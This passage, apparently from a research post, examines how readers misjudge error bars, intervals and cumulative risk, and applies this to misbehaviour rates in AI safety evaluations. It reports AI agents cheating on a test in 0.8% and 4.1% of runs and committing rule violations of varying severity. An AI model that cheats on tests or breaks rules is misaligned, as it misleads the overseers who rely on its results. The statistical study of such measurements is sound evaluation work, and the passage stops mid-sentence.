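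Animation has some drawbacks that averages across participants do not reveal. The full sequence had 940 frames and lasted 6.3 minutes before it repeated. Someone who watched for 20 seconds would see 50 frames, in which the special boulder's share of wins could easily be anywhere from 43% to 71%. The researchers also removed frames in which a slide fell outside the range of the axis, which made no difference to this task but would be a serious omission for a reader interested in the tail.

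### Conflicting results on the best display

Readers can misinterpret error bars even when the bars show the spread of individual outcomes. Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015), in *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots*, showed 96 people a chart of the concentrations of two chemicals, A and B, in vials of sea water, and asked them to estimate how often a vial contains more B than A. The bars captured 95% of the measurements of each chemical, much like the prediction intervals in the boulder contest. The correct answer was about 75%, but most people answered about 20% or 25%, which would mean that A was usually higher.

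In that earlier work, animated samples produced more accurate estimates than error bars, but in the boulder contest the two performed about equally. Hofman and colleagues think the order of the questions may explain this. Participants first gave the chance of winning with the standard boulder, which was 50%, and this may have made it obvious that the answer for the special boulder had to be higher. Very few answered below 50%. Readers of a published chart get no such hint, so prediction intervals may work less well in ordinary use than the boulder results suggest. The order of the questions does not explain the gap between confidence intervals and prediction intervals, because both groups answered the same questions in the same order.

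Such disagreements are common in research on charts. *The Noisy Work of Uncertainty Visualisation Research* (2024), a review of the field, lists explanations researchers have offered, including participants' prior beliefs, their experience of the topic, the mental effort complicated charts require, and differences between audiences. The review itself attributes the disagreements mainly to a mismatch between what experimenters want to find out and the tasks they set.

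*Visualizing Uncertainty to Promote Clinicians’ Understanding of Measurement Error* (2023) notes that how well a display works depends heavily on the kind of uncertainty it shows and the judgement its readers have to make. In one example, teachers saw test scores with the uncertainty drawn as blur or as shades of colour. Most found these displays confusing, and the displays either did not affect their decisions or worsened their interpretation.

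The boulder contest suited displays of individual outcomes. Hofman and colleagues acknowledge this for the animated samples, where the answer is the share of frames in which the special boulder wins. If they had asked whether the special boulder slides farther on average, confidence intervals would have been the natural chart to use. They did not test whether people who see prediction intervals underestimate how well researchers know the average. That mistake is plausible, because in an earlier online study that they cite, lay people who saw summary statistics from an experiment greatly overestimated how much its average would vary if someone repeated it.

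### Doctors, data scientists and professors

Everyone in the boulder contest was a lay person, and many probably had little experience of error bars. In *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, Zhang, Heck and colleagues (2023) ran three preregistered, randomised experiments with medical professionals, data scientists and tenure-track university faculty, who read statistics as part of their work. Participants saw the same scientific findings in charts that showed only inferential uncertainty, only outcome variability, or both, and then answered questions about how large and important the findings were.

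Experts who saw only inferential uncertainty significantly overestimated the effects of the treatments. Those who also saw the variation in outcomes were more accurate. Adding this variation to the charts did not, on average, change participants' other impressions of the findings, which should reassure researchers who worry that a wide scatter of points will make their work look weak.

The data scientists and faculty saw an example from research on whether violent video games make people aggressive. In one version, the researchers asked participants to read an abstract as if they were journal editors deciding whether to accept a paper. The abstract described 800 students, half of whom had played a violent game and half a non-violent one. Each student then chose how long an opponent would hear a blast of noise. The violent-game group averaged 6.81 on the measure of aggression (standard deviation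 0.51), and the other group averaged 6.65 (standard deviation 0.53).

Error bars of one standard error would extend only about 0.03 either side of these averages, so the two groups would look separate on a chart. But the individual students' scores overlap a great deal. If the scores follow bell curves, a random student from the violent-game group scores higher than a random student from the other group about 59% of the time, which is almost as close to an even chance as the boulder contest. The abstract gave both standard deviations, so a reader with statistical training could have worked this out.

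The averages came from a real experiment with roughly a quarter as many students, whose result only just passed the usual test of statistical significance (p = 0.03). A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if the treatment has no effect. With 800 students, the same averages and almost the same spread give a p-value far below 0.001. This is much stronger evidence that some difference exists, but knowing whether a student played a violent game predicts that student's behavior no better than in the smaller study. An expert who treats a small p-value or a short error bar as a sign of a large effect will therefore overestimate the effect in the larger study.

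*How prior and p-value heuristics are used when interpreting data* (Hermer, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) found that many researchers use the p-value as a shortcut for the size of an effect. Adding a p-value led researchers at all levels of seniority to report that an ambiguous graph showed a strong result. The results suggest that scientific experience may even reinforce this habit. The survey concerned p-values, not error bars, but both depend on the sample size in the same way, so misreading one is closely related to misreading the other.

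### Descriptions that reduce the mistake

Readers can make this mistake even without error bars. *Putting scientific results in perspective* (Kim, Hofman and Goldstein, 2022) found in a series of studies that lay readers overestimated how well treatments worked when they saw only the difference between two averages. Adding confidence intervals could make the overestimates worse. Dropping error bars therefore does not solve the problem, and the bare percentages common in safety evaluations could mislead readers in a similar way.

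Kim and colleagues tried three ways of telling readers about variation between individuals. The first was a plain statement about the variance. For the boulders, a writer might say that slides of the same boulder typically end about 15 metres from their average, so a difference of 4 metres is small by comparison.

The second was a standardised effect size, which is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation of individual outcomes. The best-known version is Cohen's d:

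d = (average with treatment − average without treatment) / standard deviation

For the special boulder, d is 4/15.3, or about 0.26, and for the violent video games it is 0.16/0.52, or about 0.31. Unlike a standard error or a p-value, d does not tend to get larger or smaller as a study grows, although the estimate of it becomes more precise.

The third was an analogy with a familiar difference, such as the height difference between people of different ages. Most people have seen that the older of two children is usually but not always taller. If a treatment has the same d as the height difference at a particular age gap, readers can use that experience to judge how often the treatment will make a visible difference.

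All three substantially reduced the misreading. Analogies worked as well as exact numbers, so writers can use them for readers who have never heard of a standard deviation. The writer still needs to know the spread of individual outcomes to choose an analogy of the right size.

Zhang and colleagues recommend plotting the individual data points next to the average and its error bar whenever possible, so that readers see both kinds of uncertainty at once. A hurried reader is more likely to notice the points in the chart than an explanation in the caption. The points also show features that an error bar hides, such as two separate clusters or a few extreme results.

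Plotting every point has limits too. Jaramillo and Rottman caution that it is unclear how well people can mentally combine raw data shown in a graph. They designed two studies to compare dot plots, averages with 95% confidence intervals, and charts that show both. In large samples, the points also overlap into a solid block, so the chart needs another way to show where most of them lie.

### Probability of superiority and what it measures

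The boulder and video game experiments both asked people how often a random outcome from one group beats a random outcome from another. Statisticians call this the probability of superiority, and count each tie as half a win. Lay people find this measure easier to understand than Cohen's d, but both they and researchers can easily mistake it for something else. Hofman and colleagues, for example, at one point describe it as the probability that a treatment provides a benefit, which is a different quantity.

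If the special boulder adds exactly 4 metres to every slide, it helps 100% of the time. The probability of superiority is still only 57%, because it compares a slide of the special boulder with a separate slide of the standard one, which may have been lucky.

The two quantities can even point in opposite directions. The statistician David Hand gave an example in 1992 with three equally common kinds of people:

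| | Outcome without treatment | Outcome with treatment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First kind | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| Second kind | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| Third kind | 3 | 4 | +1 |

Higher outcomes are better, so the treatment benefits two thirds of people. The probability of superiority is based on comparing each of the three outcomes with treatment (0, 2 and 4) with each of the three outcomes without it (5, 1 and 3). It is one third, because the treated outcome is higher in three of the nine comparisons (2 is higher than 1, and 4 is higher than 1 and 3). This seems to count against a treatment that helps most people.

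Whether the treatment is good depends on how bad the losses are. It lowers the average outcome by 1, because a loss of 5 outweighs two gains of 1, but someone who cared only about how many people benefit would still choose it. The probability of superiority is not enough to judge the treatment, because it ignores both the size of each difference and which outcomes belong to the same person.

It also fails to rank treatments consistently. Suppose treatment A produces outcomes of 2, 4 and 9 equally often, B produces 1, 6 and 8, and C produces 3, 5 and 7, so that all three average 5. A random outcome of A beats a random outcome of B in five comparisons out of nine. B beats C in five out of nine, and C beats A in five out of nine, so no ranking agrees with all three comparisons.

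These objections weaken the boulder results less than might be expected, because the prize depended only on which boulder went farther, so the probability of superiority was exactly what a player needed to know. The ice might be fast or slow for both players on a given day, which would make the special boulder more likely to win because less of the difference between the two slides would be due to luck. But the correlation between the players' slides would have to be about 0.97 to justify an estimate of 86%. The video game task also avoided the wording problem, because it asked explicitly about two randomly selected people.

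The payment results are harder to apply elsewhere. The comparison between the groups is sound, because everyone faced the same contest and only the chart differed. But the claim that people paid too much depends on the winner taking the whole prize. If the prize had been one Ice Dollar per metre, the special boulder would have been worth 4 Ice Dollars on average, however much individual slides varied. Many real decisions also depend on the average. A health service that treats thousands of patients, for example, may care mostly about the average benefit, for which a confidence interval is the right guide. Hofman and colleagues chose their measures for people who care about their own single outcome.

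The finding that confidence intervals lead people to underestimate the spread comes from the balls that participants placed in bins, so it does not depend on the probability of superiority.

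## Whether the same misreading applies to rates of misbehaviour

The experiments suggest a worry about safety evaluations, which has three steps:

- Reports tell readers how precisely the evaluators know a system's average misbehaviour rate, but little about how its behaviour varies.
- Readers take a precise average as a sign that the system behaves in much the same way everywhere.
- Readers therefore underestimate how often individual deployments misbehave. A deployment is one customer's use of the system, made up of many episodes.

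The claim about reports is only partly true, because many of the headline rates from 2026 were published without an interval, so readers had no error bar to misread. However, Kim and colleagues found that averages shown alone also mislead people.

The claim about readers rests on outcomes measured on a scale, such as metres or aggression scores. Slides that average 104 metres could vary by 1 metre or by 30, so a reader who sees only the average has to guess the spread. The reader has much less to guess when each outcome is recorded only as "violation" or "no violation".

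Even if both claims were true, the conclusion would not always follow. Suppose readers believe that every deployment has the average rate, when a few deployments account for most of the violations. They will underestimate how many deployments have a very high rate but overestimate how many have any violations.

### Why yes-or-no outcomes are different

If a system misbehaves in 0.8% of test episodes, the chance of a violation in a randomly chosen episode is 0.8%. Unlike an average for sliding boulders, this average fully describes the individual outcomes.

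The rate p also determines the standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)), which is 8.9 percentage points when p is 0.8% and 19.8 points when p is 4.1%. An evaluator who reported the standard deviation instead of the standard error would only be giving readers a number they could calculate themselves. The error bar would also look strange, running from about −8% to 10% for the system with the lower rate.

A 95% prediction for a single episode is no better, since it would be "no violation" for both systems. The kind of chart that helped people in the boulder contest would show no difference between two systems whose rates differ by a factor of five.

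This objection is right about single episodes, since nobody who reads that an agent cheats in 0.8% of runs will picture a run that is 0.8% dishonest. But customers usually run many episodes, and their tasks may differ from those in the test. They could still mistake the upper end of a confidence interval for the worst case, a rate per episode for a rate per deployment, or an average for the rate every user will see.

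### Taking the upper end of an interval as the worst case

In the example from the first section, a test of 10,000 independent episodes gave a rate of 1.0% and a confidence interval of 0.8% to 1.2%. Even if every customer faced exactly the same 1% risk, about one in five would have more than 12 violations in 1,000 episodes by chance. A manager who took 1.2% as the worst case would expect no customer to have that many. A larger test would make this mistake worse, because the interval's upper end would move closer to 1.0% while customers' totals varied as much as before.

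People seem to treat the ends of a range as real limits. Teigen, Løhre and Hohle (2018), in *The boundary effect*, asked 250 Americans to judge two geologists' forecasts of how far lava would flow, one of 25 to 35 km and the other of 5 to 55 km. Participants rated the wider forecast about equally correct when the lava reached 45 km and 55 km, but much less correct when it reached 65 km.

In another experiment, one geologist gave a 50% chance that a flood would extend 4 to 7 km, and the other gave a 90% chance that it would extend 2 to 9 km. The flood reached 2, 3, 8 or 9 km, always outside the narrower range but within the wider one. Participants rated the narrower forecast 3.2 on average and the wider one 6.1, on a scale from 1 (completely wrong) to 7 (completely correct). But a 50% range should miss half the time, so a single miss is little evidence of a bad forecast. When the forecaster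 described the upper limit as a distance the flood "can" reach, participants also accepted larger floods as consistent with the forecast.

Teigen and colleagues studied ranges for single events and did not set out to test how people understand confidence intervals. Kalinowski, Lai and Cumming (2018) tested this in *A Cross-Sectional Analysis of Students’ Intuitions When Interpreting CIs* with 101 students, mostly postgraduates. The students rated how likely various points inside and outside an interval were to be the true average. The correct answer is a smooth curve that falls away from the middle, with no sudden drop at the ends of the interval. For a 95% interval, about 35% of students rated all the points inside as equally likely and the next point outside as less likely.

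Those students were judging where the average lies, not what happens to individual customers. The closest evidence on individual outcomes is still Hofman and colleagues' boulder contest, where many people seem to have mistaken the confidence intervals for the range of individual slides. It is therefore plausible that readers treat the upper end of a misbehaviour rate's confidence interval as the worst case, but the evidence is indirect.

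### Taking a rate per episode as a rate per deployment

If each episode independently has a chance p of a violation, the chance of at least one violation in n episodes is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that all n episodes are free of violations. The table applies the formula to rates of 0.8% and 4.1%.

| Episodes | Chance of at least one violation at 0.8% per episode | Chance of at least one violation at 4.1% per episode |
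|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 4.1% |
| 10 | 7.7% | 34% |
| 100 | 55% | 98% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A reader who takes "0.8%" to be the chance of ever having a problem will underestimate that chance by a factor of almost 70 over 100 episodes.

Psychologists have studied this kind of judgement for decades, mostly with contraceptives and natural disasters. *Understanding cumulative risk* (McCloy, Byrne and Johnson-Laird, 2009) describes experiments from 1997 in which Doyle gave people a yearly risk and asked for the chance of at least one pregnancy or disaster over longer periods. Some participants did not realise that the chance should keep rising with time (28% for contraceptives and 16% for disasters). Nobody used the correct formula, and the most common method was to multiply the yearly risk by the number of years, which gives answers that are too high and can exceed 100%.

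These two mistakes have very different consequences for readers of a safety report. If the violation rate is 0.8% per episode, the chance of at least one violation in 100 episodes is 55%. Leaving the rate unchanged gives 0.8%, and multiplying it by the number of episodes gives 80%. Multiplying is nearly correct for small numbers of episodes, such as ten, where it gives 8%. It also gives the average number of violations for any number of episodes (0.8 in 100, or 8 in 1,000), which a customer may find more useful than the chance of at least one.

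It is less clear whether people generally underestimate cumulative risk. Fansher, Walls and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative visualizations*, summarise earlier research as showing that they do on average, but add that the average may combine one group that severely underestimates the risk with another that slightly overestimates it. *Communicating COVID-19 exposure risk with an interactive website counteracts risk misestimation* describes a similar mixture. About 4,800 people guessed the risk of COVID-19 exposure at events of different sizes. This risk grows with the number of guests, much as a customer's risk grows with the number of episodes. The guesses were only 2.5 percentage points too low on average, but many were far too low or far too high, even though the correct answers were elsewhere on the same website.

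Experts make related mistakes. Arkes, Aberegg and Arpin (2022), in *Analysis of Physicians’ Probability Estimates of a Medical Outcome*, asked 215 doctors about outcomes that depended on two events, such as a baby turning to a better position during labour and the mother then delivering it without surgery. The chance of both events can't exceed the chance of either one, but 78% of the doctors broke this rule. They overestimated the chance of both by 13 to 20 percentage points, compared with the product of their own estimates for the two events. Someone who overestimates the chance that every step goes well must underestimate the chance that at least one goes badly. However, two steps with moderate chances are very different from a thousand episodes with a tiny risk in each.

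The wording of a question can help. McCloy and colleagues took 37 people, mostly students, through problems one period at a time. Some had to work out how many of the original 1,000 people would still be unharmed after each period. Others had to work out how many of those unharmed so far would also escape harm in the next period. The second group averaged 22.0 correct answers out of 24, compared with 15.4 for the first. Stating risks as "30 out of every 100 people" instead of "30%" made no reliable difference, but each version of the experiment had only nine or ten people, so a moderate effect could easily have gone unnoticed. Breaking a problem into parts does not always help. When Arkes and colleagues asked a new group of doctors to estimate the two separate chances first, 70% still broke the rule, about the same as before.

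Evaluators could also do the calculation for their readers. In experiments on flood insurance, people bought cover more often when told of a 26% chance of at least one flood in 30 years than when told of a 1% chance each year, although the two figures describe the same risk. But the chance of at least one violation stops being informative for a busy deployment. After 1,000 episodes, it is practically 100% for both systems in the table, although one averages 8 violations and the other 41.

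Of the three mistakes, this one has the strongest evidence. A substantial minority of people seem to assume that the risk over a longer period is the same as the risk over a single period, and they would badly underestimate how often deployments misbehave. Many others would overestimate it.

### Taking an average as true of every user

*Causal quartets* (Gelman, Hullman and Kennedy, 2023) presents two sets of four graphs in which a treatment has the same average effect but affects individuals in very different ways. Readers therefore cannot tell from the average alone how the effect varies between individuals, but the graphs do not show what variation readers assume when they are given only the average.

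Some evidence comes from a survey about weather forecasts. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked 750 people in five cities what such a forecast means. Meteorologists mean that it will rain on 30% of days like tomorrow. About two thirds of the New Yorkers chose this answer, but in Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens the most common answer was that it will rain for 30% of the time. The forecast leaves out what the 30% is a share of, so people fill it in for themselves.

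Gigerenzer and colleagues also describe a psychiatrist who warned patients that the antidepressant Prozac carried a 30% to 50% chance of a sexual problem. The psychiatrist meant that three to five of every ten patients would have such a problem. Many patients thought that something would go wrong in 30% to 50% of their own sexual encounters.

A reader of a safety report could easily misread "the agent cheats in 4.1% of runs" in the same way and expect cheating in 4.1% of their own runs. Their actual rate might be close to zero or far above 4.1%, depending on how similar their work is to the scenarios in which the agent cheated.

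The Prozac story does not support the idea that this mistake makes people complacent, because the patients who misunderstood the figure worried more than they needed to. It is also only an anecdote. Misunderstanding a percentage may not change what people do with it. In the weather survey, people who thought the forecast meant a share of days would take an umbrella, on average, once the chance of rain reached 56%. The average was 54% for those who thought it meant a share of time and 51% for those who thought it meant a share of the region.

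### When individual outcomes hide a large difference

Showing individual outcomes can mislead readers in the opposite direction. On Gray Swan's test of cheating, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 4.1%. Suppose these rates are exact and someone picks one run of each model at random. If the runs are independent, the possible results are as follows.

| Result of the two runs | Share of pairs |
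|---|---|
| Neither model cheats | 95.1% |
| Only Fable cheats | 4.1% |
| Only Astra cheats | 0.8% |
| Both cheat | 0.03% |

The two models behave alike in about 95% of pairs. The independence assumption hardly matters, because the share would be between 95.1% and 96.7% however strongly the models' cheating was related.

The measures that worked well for boulders make this difference look trivial. In an animation of 50 random pairs, the models would typically behave differently in only two or three, and about one viewer in twelve would see no difference. Cohen's d is about 0.21, slightly less than the 0.26 for the two boulders. The probability of superiority, counting ties as half, is about 52% in Astra's favour.

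Yet Fable cheats five times as often as Astra, and it is the one that cheats in 84% of the pairs in which the models behave differently. Over 10,000 runs each, Astra would cheat about 80 times and Fable about 410 times. Dismissing the difference because most runs look the same would be as serious a mistake as the one made by the people who thought the special boulder almost always won.

The problem is the choice of unit, and a chart of totals for 1,000 runs would show both the difference between the models and how much each total varies by chance. If a customer runs each model 1,000 times, and every run has the published chance of cheating, the 95% prediction interval is roughly 3 to 14 cheats for Astra and 29 to 54 for Fable, so the two ranges do not overlap.

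### Who needs to know about variation

Jessica Hullman, who worked on the boulder experiments, has since become more sceptical that readers always need standardised measures of effect size. Hullman argues that the value of information about variance depends on the decision people face and its stakes. When Hullman's group re-examined one of its earlier studies, it realised that the probability of superiority was irrelevant to the choice participants had to make.

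A regulator who oversees 10 million runs can mostly rely on the average. At the published rates, one model would cheat about 80,000 times and the other about 410,000 times. If the harms add up, the total doesn't depend on whose runs they occur in, so the regulator mainly needs a confidence interval for the average. Variation matters if a single failure could be disastrous, or if most of the harm falls on one group of people.

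Suppose a company plans to deploy one of the models for 1,000 runs a month, and its staff can investigate 20 cases of cheating a month. Astra would almost never exceed that capacity and Fable nearly always would, so the averages are enough to choose between them. But if a third model averaged 18 cases a month, the company would also need to know how much the monthly total varied and whether its own kind of work produces more cheating than the test. It couldn't learn the latter from any amount of information about single runs of other tasks.

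A single user with one task will most likely get an honest run from either model. Whether Astra's cheating rate, which is 3.3 percentage points lower, is worth paying for depends on how much damage cheating would cause. Switching from Fable to Astra saves an average of 33 cents if cheating would cause $10 of damage, and $3,300 if it would cause $100,000. A chart of individual runs adds nothing to this calculation, but a separate rate for tasks like the user's own could change it completely.

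### An experiment with evaluation reports

No published experiment appears to have tested how readers interpret the misbehaviour rates in AI evaluation reports. The research on weather, contraceptives and boulders suggests mistakes they might make, but not how often they make them. A randomised experiment could measure this, ideally with separate groups of regulators' staff, people who buy AI systems for companies, and ordinary users.

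Each participant would read one of four reports on the same fictional system, which has a misbehaviour rate of 1.0%:

- the rate alone
- the rate with a confidence interval of 0.8% to 1.2%, from a test of 10,000 episodes
- the rate with a confidence interval of 0.98% to 1.02%, from a test of a million episodes
- the rate and the 0.8% to 1.2% interval, plus a statement that 95% of customers who run 1,000 episodes will see between 4 and 17 violations

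All the reports would state that episodes are independent and that every customer faces the same risk. Participants would then place 100 balls in bins, as in the boulder contest. Each ball would stand for a customer who runs 1,000 episodes, and each bin for a number of violations. The researchers should pay more for accurate answers.

The main comparison would be between the two reports that give only the rate and an interval. The interval from a million episodes is a tenth as wide as the one from the smaller test, but the correct spread of the balls is only about 5% narrower. If people who read about the larger test place the balls much closer together than the other group does, they are mistaking precision for uniform behaviour, and the worry applies to yes-or-no outcomes after all. If both groups spread the balls about equally, the worry loses its main support.

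Participants would also estimate the chance of a violation in one random episode and of at least one violation in 100 episodes. The correct answers are 1% and 63%. If nearly everyone gets the first one right, the yes-or-no objection is correct about single episodes. An answer of 1% to the second question would show that someone had left the rate unchanged, and an answer of 100% would suggest that they had multiplied it by 100.

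The researchers could test whether people take an average as true of every customer by giving other participants a report that doesn't say all customers face the same risk. They would then ask how many of 100 customers have a rate above 5%, and include the correct answer, "impossible to tell", as an option.

A last task would check for the opposite mistake by asking participants how much they would pay to use a system with a rate of 0.8% instead of one with a rate of 4.1%, given a stated number of runs and a stated cost for each violation. Some would see the outcomes of single runs, and others would see totals for 1,000 runs. If seeing single runs led people to offer far less than the better system was worth, that display would be harmful even if it improved their answers about variation.

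With about 400 people reading each report, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups. That difference is about a third of the effect on payments in the first boulder experiment.

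## How deployments can differ when the average is the same

An average misbehaviour rate does not determine how many customers will have a problem. Suppose many customers install the same system, each runs it for 100 episodes, and 1% of all episodes contain a violation. Deployments then average one violation each, but the share with at least one could be anywhere from 1% to 63%, even if each deployment's episodes are independent of one another.

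### Three patterns that average 1%

At one extreme, every deployment has the same 1% violation rate. The chance that a deployment has no violations in its 100 episodes is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.366, so about 63% of deployments have at least one.

At the other extreme, 1% of deployments misbehave in every episode and the other 99% never do. The average violation rate is still 1%, because one deployment in a hundred has 100 violations and the rest have none.

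Between these extremes, the rate may vary smoothly from one deployment to the next. Statisticians often describe such variation with a beta distribution, which covers the numbers between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, α and β. Its average is α/(α + β), so a Beta(0.1, 9.9) distribution has an average of 1%. Most deployments would have rates very close to zero, with half below about 0.006%, but about 6% would have rates above 5%. These parameters are illustrative and do not come from data on real customers.

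To find the share of deployments with a violation, take a random deployment and go through its episodes in order. The first has a 1% chance of a violation. If it is clean, the deployment is a little more likely to be one with a low rate. For a beta distribution the adjustment is simple, because each clean episode adds 1 to β. The chance of a violation in the second episode is therefore 0.1/11, or 0.91%, and after 99 clean episodes it is 0.1/109, or 0.09%. The chance that all 100 are clean is

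(9.9/10) × (10.9/11) × … × (108.9/109) ≈ 0.783

so about 22% of deployments have at least one violation.

| How rates vary | Deployments with at least 1 violation | Deployments with at least 5 | Average number in affected deployments |
|---|---|---|---|
| All deployments at 1% | 63% | 0.3% | 1.6 |
| Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 22% | 7% | 4.6 |
| 1% always misbehave, the rest never | 1% | 1% | 100 |

Which pattern looks worst depends on what the reader counts. Equal rates affect the most customers, but almost none of them has five violations. The beta pattern has the most customers with five or more. With a threshold of 50 violations, the all-or-nothing pattern is the worst, because 1% of its deployments reach 50, compared with fewer than one in 10,000 under the beta pattern.

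So averages hide frequent misbehaviour in some counts but not in others. A reader who mistakes a 1% rate per episode for a 1% rate per deployment would be right by luck under the all-or-nothing pattern, where the two rates are equal.

The patterns also differ in how much customers can learn from their own early episodes. If all deployments have the same rate, a violation in the first episode leaves the chance of one in the next at 1%. Under the beta pattern, it raises that chance to 1.1/11, or 10%. Under the all-or-nothing pattern, it raises the chance to 100%, and the customer should stop using the system at once.

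### Why unequal rates leave fewer deployments affected

As p rises, the chance of at least one violation in n episodes, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, climbs steeply at first and then levels off, because it cannot exceed 100%. With 100 episodes, raising p from 0% to 1% adds 63 percentage points, but raising it from 1% to 2% adds only 23.

Suppose all deployments start at a 1% violation rate, then half improve to 0% and half worsen to 2%. The average rate stays at 1%, but the share of deployments with a violation falls from 63% to 43%, because it drops by 63 percentage points in the first half and rises by 23 in the second.

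The curve is concave because its second derivative, −n(n − 1)(1 − p)ⁿ⁻², is never positive. By Jensen's inequality, the average height of a concave curve over several points is at most its height at their average. So for a fixed average rate, differences in rate between deployments either lower the share that have a violation or leave it the same.

The total number of violations does not fall, so the affected deployments must have more on average. Their average is the overall average per deployment divided by the share of deployments affected. In the example above, it rises from 1.6 (1/0.63) before the change to 2.3 (1/0.43) after it.

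The effect grows with the length of the deployment. For a single episode, the curve is a straight line and the three patterns produce the same result.

| Episodes per deployment | All at 1% | Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 1% always misbehave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.0% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 22% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 37% | 1% |

The same arithmetic applies within an episode. *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark in which several agents share a computer and their work can conflict, grades each task with a series of separate checks. It compared the number of failed checks per task with the number expected if checks failed independently, and found that failures clustered for all 15 models. After an adjustment for difficulty, the clustering remained on easy and intermediate tasks for the strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. The paper's explanation is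 that these agents sometimes misunderstand the whole task and so fail many checks at once.

For example, an agent might fail 5% of checks, with ten checks per task. If the checks were independent, about 40% of tasks would have at least one failure. If all ten checks in a task always passed or failed together, only 5% of tasks would have a failure, but the agent would fail all ten checks in each of them.

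### What the interval in the example shows

The example evaluation from the first section has 200 scenarios, 50 episodes of each, and 100 violations. The violations could be scattered by chance, with 121 scenarios having none, 61 having one, 15 having two and 3 having three. Or they could all come from two scenarios that produce a violation in every episode.

As the first section showed, Miller's clustered standard error is about 0.10 percentage points if the violations are scattered and 0.70 if two scenarios account for them all, so a correct interval is wider when violations are concentrated. But a reader who sees only "1.0%, standard error 0.7" cannot tell whether the system always gets two kinds of task wrong or the evaluator has not done much testing. A test of 200 independent episodes with two violations would produce the same two numbers.

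Miller also recommends reporting the number of clusters next to the number of questions, which would help here. A reader who knows that the test had 10,000 episodes in 200 scenarios can work out that the standard error would have been 0.10 if the episodes were independent. The published standard error is seven times as large, so its square is about 50 times as large. This factor matches the number of episodes per scenario, which happens when each scenario always or never produces a violation. Few readers will do this calculation, and it still does not identify the two scenarios.

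The interval can widen only if the test includes the bad scenarios. If 1% of scenarios always produce violations, a random sample of 200 has a 13% chance of including none of them. The evaluator would then report a violation rate of 0% with a standard error of zero.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make a similar objection to average success rates, which can be the same for an agent that fails on particular tasks and one that fails at random. The consistency measure they propose, and use to measure variation between runs, is the average of (2p − 1)² across tasks, where p is the success rate on each task. It equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails on each task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time on every task.

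This measure hardly responds to rare violations. In the example, it would be 1.00 for the system with two bad scenarios and 0.96 for a system with a 1% rate in every scenario. A reader would probably call both systems very consistent.

Even a full list of results by scenario does not settle how many customers will have a problem, because that also depends on what each customer does. Take the version with two bad scenarios, and suppose that each customer runs 100 episodes:

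- If each episode is a random draw from all 200 scenarios, every customer has a 1% rate and 63% see a violation.
- If each customer works on ten scenarios, with ten episodes of each, about 10% see a violation, and those customers average about ten.
- If each customer works on only one scenario, 1% see a violation, and they see 100.

The same test results are thus consistent with both extremes in the earlier table. A company whose staff use an agent for many kinds of office work is closer to the first case, and one that uses it to process a single kind of invoice is closer to the last.

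### Harms of different sizes

So far every violation has counted the same. Suppose instead that one system causes $100 of damage in one episode out of 100, and another causes $100,000 of damage in one episode out of 100,000. Both cause an average of $1 of damage per episode.

A test of 10,000 episodes would give a good estimate for the first system, since it would contain about 100 harmful episodes. For the second system, the chance that the test contains no harmful episodes is (1 − 1/100,000)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%, so the evaluator would usually estimate an average of $0 and conclude that the system is harmless. In the other 10% of tests, there would be at least one harmful episode, and the estimated average would be $10 or more, at least ten times the true average of $1.

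The standard deviation adds information here, although it did not for yes-or-no verdicts. The standard deviation of damage per episode is about $10 for the first system and about $316 for the second. But an evaluator has to estimate it from the same test, and when the test contains no harmful episode, the estimate is zero. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes a more efficient way to estimate the probability of harmful outputs.

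Rabanser and colleagues score how often an agent breaks a rule separately from how severe the violations are. A language model rates each violation as low, medium or high severity, weighted 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of the violations. They leave this score out of their overall measure of reliability because an average would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

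However, the safety score is itself an average, so an agent with low-severity violations in 4% of tasks gets the same score, 0.99, as an agent with high-severity violations in 1%. Under the score's weights, the worst violation also counts only four times as much as the mildest, whereas the two systems above differ by a factor of 1,000 in the damage they do. Readers interested in rare disasters should look at the two separate scores, and preferably at the violations themselves.

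Evaluations can also report percentiles. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) scores a model's answers to 700 harmful prompts with a classifier that estimates the probability that each answer is harmful. The headline figure is the share of prompts with a probability above 0.4, so 0.41 and 0.99 count the same. The study also reports the probability at seven points in the distribution, from the 10th percentile to the 99th. The 99th percentile depends on very few answers, because only seven of the 700 prompts lie beyond it.

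### The average of the worst outcomes

Finance has measured rare losses for longer, and its best-known measure is value at risk. *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) defines it as the lowest amount that the loss will stay at or below with a chosen probability, usually 90%, 95% or 99%.

Value at risk is a poor way to compare the two systems because it doesn't reflect damage beyond its threshold. At 99%, it is $0 for both, because at least 99% of episodes cause no damage. At 99.9%, it is $100 for the first and still $0 for the second, so the system that can cause $100,000 of damage looks safer.

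The value at risk for individual episodes can also understate their combined risk. Suppose two independent episodes each have a 1% chance of causing $100 of damage. The 99% value at risk is $0 for each, but the chance that at least one causes damage is 1.99%, so the 99% value at risk for the pair is $100. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) describes this kind of failure as a major criticism of value at risk, because managers who rely on it may see no reason to spread their risks.

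Conditional value at risk, which Acerbi and Tasche call expected shortfall, is the average loss in the worst share of cases, such as the worst 1% at the 99% level. Rockafellar and Uryasev define it as the expected loss given that the loss is at or above the value at risk, and assume for simplicity that the distribution has no jumps. The two systems don't meet this assumption, because an episode in either system loses nothing or a fixed amount. Applying the definition literally at the 99% level would mean averaging over all episodes, since every loss is at least $0, and would give $1.

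Acerbi and Tasche's version avoids the problem. Write q for the share of worst cases, v for the value at risk and L for the loss. Then

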